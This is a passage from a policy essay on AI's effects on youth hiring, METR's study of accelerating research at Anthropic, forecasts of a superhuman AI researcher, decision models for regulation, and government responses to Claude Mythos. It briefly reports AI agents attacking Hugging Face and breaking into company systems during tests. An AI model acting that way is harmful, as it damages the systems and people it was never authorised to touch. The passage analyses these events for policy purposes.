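Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations but grew by about 10% in the other three. By the study's measure, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

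The gap comes from firms hiring fewer replacements. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, but its pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which are often large in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite other researchers' 2026 study of Californian unemployment claims, which suggests higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

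The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a study of French hiring on 8 October 2026. They matched administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 to a central bank survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. This is close to what Palagashvili asked Congress for. To score exposure to AI, the researchers had Claude agents rate how well generative AI could perform each of 16,740 workplace skills, then lowered the scores for tasks that need experience or human contact, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*.

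In the French occupations most exposed to AI, employers signed 28.3% fewer permanent contracts with people aged 21 to 29 in March 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 7.5% fewer in the least exposed occupations. Permanent hiring of young software developers and engineers fell by 42%. Employers don't seem to have switched to temporary contracts instead, because total hiring of young people also fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations while rising by 1% in the least exposed ones, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*.

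Employment may have fallen by less than hiring, because fewer workers also left. Among young French workers in exposed jobs, departures from permanent posts fell by 23%. If 100 people used to join an occupation each year and 100 used to leave, about 72 would now join and 77 would leave, so the occupation would lose only five workers a year. Of about 6,000 firms that answered questions about AI, nearly 600 used it intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of young people had developed less favourably at these firms than at others, but that their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

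More reassuringly, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence in household surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause of the decline, one would expect hiring to have fallen more in the jobs where it could more easily replace people.

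| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payrolls of ADP clients | Administrative records of hires and departures | Household surveys |
| Main measure | Number of people employed | Permanent contracts signed | Hiring rate |
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| Change in highly exposed jobs since late 2022 | Down 11% | Down 28.3% | From 3.2% to 3% |
| Change in less exposed jobs since late 2022 | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4% to 3.3% |

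### Why the studies differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the ages of the workers counted. The Canadian age group includes teenagers and people close to 30. In the American data, employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI for workers aged 22 to 25, but by only 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, so a wider age group could hide much of the effect. Statistics Canada (2026) also considers how far AI could complement workers in a job, not only how exposed the job is, so the two studies may classify the same occupation differently.

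Canada and the United States may also really differ. Economists at TD, a Canadian bank, found that workers whom AI is likely to replace had fared much better in Canada than in the United States since late 2022. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had become less likely to find work in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones, while job losses and departures stayed similar in both groups. This looks more like the American pattern, although it goes back to 2019, before ChatGPT.

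The American study may also overstate the national effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13.2 points less than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the government survey. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and most of the difference came from education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that young people who would once have joined ADP's larger clients now work for small new firms outside the sample.

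### Why it is hard to blame AI

Researchers can't observe the same economy without ChatGPT, and AI was not the only thing that changed in 2022. American interest rates began rising that March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When the first version of the ADP study came out in 2025, Google economists said that interest rates explained its results, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which only reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Interest rates therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and may not fully capture how office jobs responded to the later increases.

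Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made a bigger difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at work that people learn through formal education. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

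The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Highly exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers could stay at home, and their advantage among young workers grew by about 13 points. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 only undid the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took it well below its 2018 and 2019 level. Canadian programmers may have had a similar boom. Their hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9% after 2022, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, thinks firms may simply have hired too many people then.

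The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI. Using online profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in their payroll data. The French researchers suggest that remote work may have pushed firms to write down their procedures, which made the work easier to automate. If so, remote work affects employment partly through AI.

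The best evidence for AI's role in the American study is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar decline where people mainly use it as an aid. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. It suggests that AI explains some of the gap, but it doesn't show how much, and the data on how people use Claude come from a single company's customers.

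Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can misstate AI's effect on jobs. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire differently anyway. A successful adopter may also take customers from a rival, so that jobs disappear at a firm that never used AI. In France, the researchers only had data on how intensively firms used AI for early 2026, long after hiring had begun to diverge.

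### How large a loss a monthly survey can show

Government survey results also vary by chance. A sample may include slightly more or fewer young accountants than the last one, even if their real number has not changed.

In the American Community Survey, the 2.2-point gap had a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The true gap could have been as large as 5.5 points, or exposed occupations could have done slightly better. Statisticians can be reasonably confident that the true gap isn't zero only if the measured gap exceeds 3.3 points.

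The monthly CPS reaches far fewer people. The margin of error grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so if the CPS sample is one thirty-sixth as large, which is roughly right, its margin is six times as wide:

3.3 × √36 = 19.8 percentage points.

If 3 million young people worked in the most exposed occupations, an invented but plausible figure, one month of the CPS could show a shortfall only once it reached about 600,000 jobs, or 20%. The annual survey could show a shortfall of about 100,000. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations didn't reach 20 points until mid-2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. An official who relied on single months of the CPS might not have been able to see the gap until then.

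Averaging 12 months of the CPS would, at best, reduce the margin of error to 19.8 ÷ √12, or about 5.7 points. The actual reduction would be smaller, because officials interview many of the same households more than once. The average would also be about six months out of date. A sudden loss of jobs across all ages and occupations would be much easier to detect, because the whole sample would count. But the losses that researchers suspect so far are concentrated in a small group, and the survey's estimates are least precise for small groups.

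Adding occupations to employers' wage records would largely avoid the sampling problem. These records already cover most employees, so officials would not have to estimate from a few dozen people. The records arrive later than monthly survey results, and many employers use vague job titles, but a precise figure may still be more useful than an earlier one with a 20-point margin of error.

### What governments could do with the data

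In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes several ways to slow job losses or soften their effects. Wage insurance would compensate people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. If a claims handler's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year. Tax incentives could encourage employers to keep staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei thinks a large part of the workforce might need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains.

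These policies need different data. To price wage insurance, officials would need to know how much people earn before and after they lose a job. To target retention incentives, they would need to know which employers were about to cut jobs, since otherwise much of the money would go to firms that weren't planning to. Before committing to permanent income support, they would want to know whether displaced workers eventually found other work, which could take years to establish.

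Amodei accepts that the best choice depends on what kind of job loss AI brings, and the evidence so far weakens the case for two of his suggestions. Wage insurance can't help a graduate who has never had a job, and tax incentives for keeping existing staff might even lead employers to recruit fewer beginners. If the main problem is hiring, subsidies for first jobs or apprenticeships look more promising. Governments can use hiring data to check whether it is, even if economists never agree on how much of the decline AI caused. Hickenlooper is working on a bill to support apprenticeships and training that use AI.

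A common and partly valid objection is that collecting data changes nothing if no one has prepared a response. The gap for young American workers widened from 15% to 19% in less than a year, while Congress mostly debated how to collect more data. A legislature without a plan for an 11% fall in young people's employment would probably also lack one for a 20% fall.

But governments need to collect some data before they have a response ready. The French researchers could not go back and measure how firms had used AI in 2023. A government that starts asking only after large job losses will likewise not know what firms and workers were doing beforehand. This is a good reason to add questions to surveys and occupations to wage records now, but a much weaker reason to collect voluntary usage data that no official plans to use.

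### Automatic triggers

Legislators could also use an if-then rule, as Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October 2026. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that his bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%.

The United States already has a scheme of this kind. Since 1970, federal law has provided up to 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits, or 20 in some cases, when unemployment in a state is high and has risen compared with recent years. Nobody has to show why people lost their jobs, which is a great advantage for AI policy because employers fail to answer that question on layoff notices and economists are still arguing about it.

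The scheme also shows how a trigger can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising in many states. Under the original rule, extra benefits would have stopped while jobs were still scarce, so Congress let states compare their rates with those from years further back. A similar test would work badly if AI reduced employment permanently. Unemployment would rise, settle at a higher level and stop meeting the test, even though the jobs had not come back.

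Wyden's threshold avoids this because it is a fixed level, but only a very large shock would reach it. If unemployment began at 4.5%, it would have to rise by four points, or 6.8 million people in a labour force of about 170 million. Hawley has cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, in which case the trigger would work as intended. But the 600,000 missing jobs in the survey example would add less than half a point to the rate. Many of the young people affected could not claim unemployment benefits anyway, because states generally require a record of past earnings.

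A trigger based on young people's employment in exposed occupations could respond earlier, but the monthly survey is too imprecise to track that employment, and private payroll data would be a risky basis for a law. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they processed ADP's records, their estimates that adjust for changes at each firm were quite sensitive to the new methods. Legislators could instead use a broader measure, such as the share of all people aged 22 to 25 who have a job. This would be easier to measure each month, but it would also fall in ordinary recessions.

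The harm from such false alarms depends on the response. If a recession triggers longer benefits, the money still goes to people who need it. But a tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment, as in a proposal described by CBS News, could charge those companies for job losses caused by high interest rates or a trade war.

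## The argument that these measures are too weak if AI improves quickly

The main argument against relying on transparency laws, chip controls and labour data is that a government may have less time to respond to a dangerous AI system than to rising unemployment. A trigger that extends unemployment benefits can wait for several months of bad figures, because longer benefits still help people who have already lost their jobs. The argument gets stronger if AI starts to improve faster than it does now.

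In his June essay, Amodei compares policymakers with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs five premises:

1. AI capabilities may soon grow faster than they do now, because AI is taking over more of the research.
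2. Governments usually need years to pass a law and put it into effect.
3. Decisive evidence of a danger may come too late for them to do so.
4. Transparency laws, chip controls and labour data inform a government or delay its rivals, but they cannot stop a dangerous system.
5. Information does not by itself make politicians willing to act.

If all five claims are true, a government that has only these measures will probably respond too late. The argument doesn't depend on rapid progress being certain, since even a modest chance of it could justify doing more.

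### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that progress is speeding up is METR's study of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

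The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into a single score, so that researchers can compare models over time. Epoch AI created the original index and describes it in *Epoch Capabilities Index*. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

Since that month, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing everything they had seen, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or another model can grade, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

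The confidence interval understates the doubt, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

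METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly because it helped human researchers work faster. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up as much as individual tasks do, because someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may show nothing useful.

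The researchers found no convincing sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would hold Anthropic back within 12 months, although their view changed several times as they learned more. They also understood that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but some staff described early signs that this might change soon.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report, including much of the analysis of what might slow progress. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

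Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion on it. One METR researcher received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Investors in the company's planned share sale would probably welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. None of this shows that METR's estimate is wrong, but readers have good evidence only that one company's test scores are rising faster. There is much weaker evidence of how much faster or why.

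### Evidence for a smaller speedup

In August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, as the Institute for Progress reported. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's findings, because METR studied one company and had scores for models that outsiders had never used. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could treat Claude Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Later internal models make that interpretation harder to believe, and they raised the estimate of Anthropic's speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic finished training the newest of them in September or October, after Epoch AI's finding.

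Progress has also accelerated before for other reasons. In an earlier analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method like this can raise scores quickly for a while without starting a cycle in which AI keeps speeding up AI research. The Institute for Progress says developers may need full automation just to keep improving their models at the current rate.

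OpenAI's own figures imply a much smaller effect than METR's. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, two days after California sued the company. On OpenAI's version of the same index, its best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the general trend since late 2024.

Yet OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its members for three months to keep its coding agents. Staff still credited people with most of the important ideas behind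 the latest models. OpenAI's experience so far suggests that AI can be very useful to researchers without doubling the speed of progress.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues against the faster forecasts. He uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified requests, and about nine minutes for Google. By his figures, estimates based on test scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

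Naam is right that success on tidy tests exaggerates what AI can do with real research. But a 33-fold gap is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is only about five doublings. AI would close it in about three years if the length of tasks it can do doubled every seven months, or in a year and a half if progress were twice as fast. Naam responds that performance on real work is also improving more slowly than forecasters expected, but his comparison covers only June to October. A few more months of data from OpenAI and Google would help settle this. For now, there is a good case for some acceleration, but the claim that the pace of progress has doubled lastingly across the industry depends too much on one company's redacted evidence.

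### Forecasts for 2027

METR's study immediately affected forecasts by the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

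The group took METR's estimate to mean that AI was multiplying the speed of Anthropic's progress by 1.7, because a rate of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is roughly 0.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

They then made forecasts in several ways. Simple extensions of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median forecast was February 2027. This model assumes that better AI speeds up AI development, so a higher starting speed brings every later date forward.

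The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them depend on Anthropic's figures or on METR's reading of them. A result that was very unlikely under a model is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with theirs but reached no firm conclusion. Their forecasting record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

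Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This standard is sensible because forecasts can move by a year or more in three months, which makes them a poor basis for a plan that works on only one date.

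### Slow laws and late evidence

Experience in California and New York gives some idea of response time, the time between a clear warning and a government measure taking effect. In California, SB 53 took effect almost two years after the introduction of SB 1047, a much stronger bill. In New York, developers' duties under the RAISE Act will begin about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

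Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after President Trump declared the COVID-19 pandemic a national emergency. Officials can also use powers they already have, as the US government did when it applied export controls to AI models in June 2026.

But sending people money is simpler than deciding which AI systems are dangerous, and Congress acted only after the pandemic had begun to do serious harm. Agencies can also be slow to use the powers they already have. The Commerce Department took about three years to clarify that its 2023 chip rule covered rented computing power. A government could respond quickly, but it would be risky to plan on that.

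If evidence arrives late, even a government that acts fast would have too little time. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its models now scored too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure improvement. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup of just under two times, and the company considered a larger effect plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public learned this in November, by which time Anthropic had trained at least one more model.

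Other evidence is also less reliable than officials would like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with insufficiently detailed questions. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

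But governments have had several warnings before any catastrophe. Claude Mythos showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei calls the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable". If he is right, governments already know enough to act on some dangers without waiting for more evidence.

This objection is convincing for hacking, because attacks usually have a victim and leave evidence. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence could be an outbreak, or for automated research, which companies can do for months without outsiders noticing. The evidence may also remain disputed. OpenAI published its more modest figures 13 days after METR's study, and both sides could reasonably claim that the evidence supported them. Legislators who wait for experts to agree may run out of time to pass a law.

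### What the measures can stop

Supporters of disclosure and labour statistics can fairly reply that these measures are meant to give warning, which is useful if somebody else can act on it. The measures can also restrain developers indirectly. A company that has to publish its safety assessment may delay a release to avoid embarrassment. Chip controls can put a very large training run out of a Chinese company's reach.

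These effects are limited. Under transparency laws, a company still decides how much embarrassment it can accept. Chip controls do not restrain American developers, and labour statistics restrain no one. These limits apply less to the European Union, whose AI Act, unlike the American transparency laws, also lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

Even the power to block a release would not cover the risks from models used only inside a company. The models that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration were all unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under SB 53, the state normally receives a summary of risks from internal use every three months. If capabilities doubled every 3.5 months, they could nearly double between one summary and the next.

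Officials could understand a threat fully and still be unable to protect people in time. The Institute for Progress cites biology, where existing AI models can design working viral genomes. Developing and distributing a defence against a new virus could take far longer than designing the virus. If automated research brought such capabilities sooner, earlier information would help only if governments used it to restrict access or build defences before an attack.

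### Information and political will

METR published its study two days after the midterm elections, when most American news was about the results. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, so more information about AI's dangers was unlikely to change its interests.

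There is some hope that governments will act. In *A deal not worth making* (Transformer, October 2025), Shakeel Hashim argues that voters are worried about AI and want governments to regulate it. He also doubts that the industry's campaign money will be as decisive as many people fear. Pressure can also come from inside the industry, as it did in the letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. Amodei thinks policymakers have become more open to action since Mythos.

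General worry about AI doesn't easily lead to a law on frontier models, though. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and senators who want to regulate AI may want different things. Hashim agrees with the analyst Anton Leicht that concerns about children and jobs will probably get more attention than frontier risks as AI becomes a larger political issue. The premise that information is not enough is therefore right, even if information makes action more likely.

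A disaster might create strong political will, but not necessarily for good policy. The Institute for Progress fears that politicians under pressure could adopt hasty measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would also slow safety research and useful applications. Information that changes no votes this year could still be valuable then, because it would help officials decide which activities to restrict.

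### What happens to the cost table if governments are late

The invented cost table that compared doing nothing, strict rules and preparation assumed that a prepared government would always act in time. Preparing cost 2 if progress was slow and 32 if it was fast. Now let q be the chance that the response arrives in time when progress is fast. If it arrives late, the government pays 2 for preparing and also suffers the full loss of 100. The average cost in the fast future becomes

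32q + 102(1 − q) = 102 − 70q.

With the same 30% chance of fast progress, the average cost of preparing across both futures is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (102 − 70q) = 32 − 21q.

The average loss from preparing is 11 if the government is always in time, as in the original example, and 32 if it never is. Strict rules have an average loss of 23 whether or not the government is in time, so they do better than preparing when q, the chance that it is in time, is below 9 ÷ 21, or about 0.43.

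As the chance of acting in time, q, falls, minimax regret favours strict rules before average cost does. The largest regret from strict rules is 20, in the slow future. In the fast future, the regret from preparing is now (102 − 70q) − 30, or 72 − 70q, which is more than 20 when q is below about 0.74. A government with an even chance of acting in time would therefore prepare if it wanted to minimise average cost, but choose strict rules if it wanted to minimise its maximum regret.

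The value of q depends on how fast AI improves after the warning. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles four times between the warning and serious danger, from one hour to 16. If each doubling takes seven months, the government has 28 months to act, and a law that takes 24 months is in place four months before the danger. If progress is twice as fast, the government has only 14 months, and the same law is ten months late.

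Nobody knows exactly how long a law will take. If any time from 12 to 36 months is equally likely, the average is still 24 months, and q is the share of that range that falls before the danger arrives. If 28 months are available, q is (28 − 12) ÷ (36 − 12), or 0.67. The table uses the same method for four speeds of progress. All its figures are illustrative.

| Time for one doubling | Time from warning to danger | Chance of acting in time (q) | Average cost of preparing | Maximum regret of preparing |
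|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 0.67 | 18 | 25 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 0.50 | 21.5 | 37 |
| 4.5 months | 18 months | 0.25 | 27 | 55 |
| 3.5 months | 14 months | 0.08 | 30 | 66 |

Strict rules have an average cost of 23 and a maximum regret of 20 in every row. Preparing has a lower average cost than strict rules only at the two slower speeds. The six-month row is roughly the seven-month trend with progress 17% faster, as in OpenAI's figures. The last row uses METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

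A doubling time of seven months may already be too slow a starting point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives two estimates of the current doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete: four months from Kokotajlo and 4.5 from Lifland. However, Naam's data suggest that software tests exaggerate progress on real work, and nobody has shown that danger increases at the same rate as task length.

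Faster growth also reduces the benefit of an early warning. If better disclosure revealed the danger one doubling sooner, the government would gain seven months at the slower pace but only 3.5 at the faster one. Those 3.5 months would raise q from 0.08 to about 0.23, and preparing would still cost 27 on average. Halving the time needed for a law, to between six and 18 months, would help much more, raising q to 0.67 and bringing the cost back down to 18. So the calculation also supports preparing responses in advance, not only imposing strict rules now.

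The comparison also depends on how likely the fast future is. If its probability rose from 30% to 50%, the average loss would be 25 under strict rules and 52 − 35q under preparation, where q is the chance that the government acts in time. Preparation would then be better only if q were at least 77%. Evidence of acceleration therefore weakens the case for preparation in two ways, because it makes the fast future more likely and leaves less time to respond.

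### If early rules miss the danger

The comparison so far favours strict rules because it assumes they address the right danger. The original table gives them a total loss of 30 if progress is fast. If 20 of that is the burden of the rules themselves, as in the slow future, the other 10 is harm they fail to prevent. That means they prevent 90 out of a possible 100 in harm, which is a lot to expect of rules that legislators write before they know what the danger will look like.

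Suppose the rules prevent only half as much harm. Their cost in the fast future rises to 20 + 55 = 75, and their average cost rises to

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 75 = 36.5.

This is more than the average cost of preparing even if the government never acts in time. With 3.5-month doublings, strict rules would have to prevent about three-quarters of the 90 in harm to have the lowest average cost of the three policies. But under minimax regret, the half-effective rules would still do slightly better than preparing at that speed, with a maximum regret of 20 compared with 21, because they would prevent some of the harm in the fast future.

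Amodei, who used to make this objection, now thinks some of the dangers are clear enough to target. That is plausible for hacking, since developers and governments have seen what current models can do and can test later ones for the same abilities. A legislature could also correct a badly aimed rule if doing so did not take another two years.

Late rules may be badly targeted too, especially if legislators write them in a panic. Test results and experienced staff should help a government write better rules whenever it acts, an advantage of preparing that the table leaves out. This matters most for automated research, where experts disagree about how much AI is speeding it up and what a safe limit would be. A legislator who wanted to set that limit in November 2026 would have needed some of the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's report.

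## How governments responded when risks appeared in 2026

In 2026, American officials had to respond to a model that was unusually good at hacking, then to a reported weakness in its successor's safeguards, and then to AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests. Before these events, they had relied mostly on chip controls, state disclosure laws and voluntary cooperation from developers.

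### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the company gave access to 11 large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. The aim was to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), though checking and repairing them took longer than finding them.

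Anthropic says it briefed senior officials on what the model could do in attack and defence before any outsider used it. About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security on a call with the heads of the main AI companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. On the day of the launch, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks and urged them to protect their systems (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026)).

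The rest of the government was less well prepared. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, still could not use the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA) could. In June, Defense One (2026) reported complaints from federal technology officials that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model. California's cybersecurity centre issued a public bulletin on 28 April, three weeks after the launch, and misdated the launch by a week (California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026)).

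The White House also began to decide who could use the model. In late April it rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says officials worried about security and thought Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but it held off on the expansion anyway. Some weeks later the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

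No statute gave the White House this veto. In *Locked Down*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that developers complied with such requests partly because they feared something worse and partly because their own models had begun to alarm them.

A formal policy took eight weeks. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning to object that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the White House would overreact to the next threat. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release, down from 90 in the draft.

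Under the final text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says explicitly that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and that the order provides no new money.

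Voluntary cooperation helped most in this case. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and it chose to warn officials and restrict the model. SB 53 could at most have required Anthropic to publish a report by the day outsiders began using the model, and by then senior officials had already received a fuller briefing. Chip controls may have given defenders more time by slowing Chinese developers, but Anthropic expected many other companies, some of them American, to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Labour data was not relevant to this case.

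The government lacked the legal power to restrict the model if Anthropic had released it to everyone. It also had no reliable way to get the model quickly to agencies such as CISA that could have used it for defence. Software owners could at least start repairs within weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that defences against biological threats would take far longer.

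### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Both were offline three days later.

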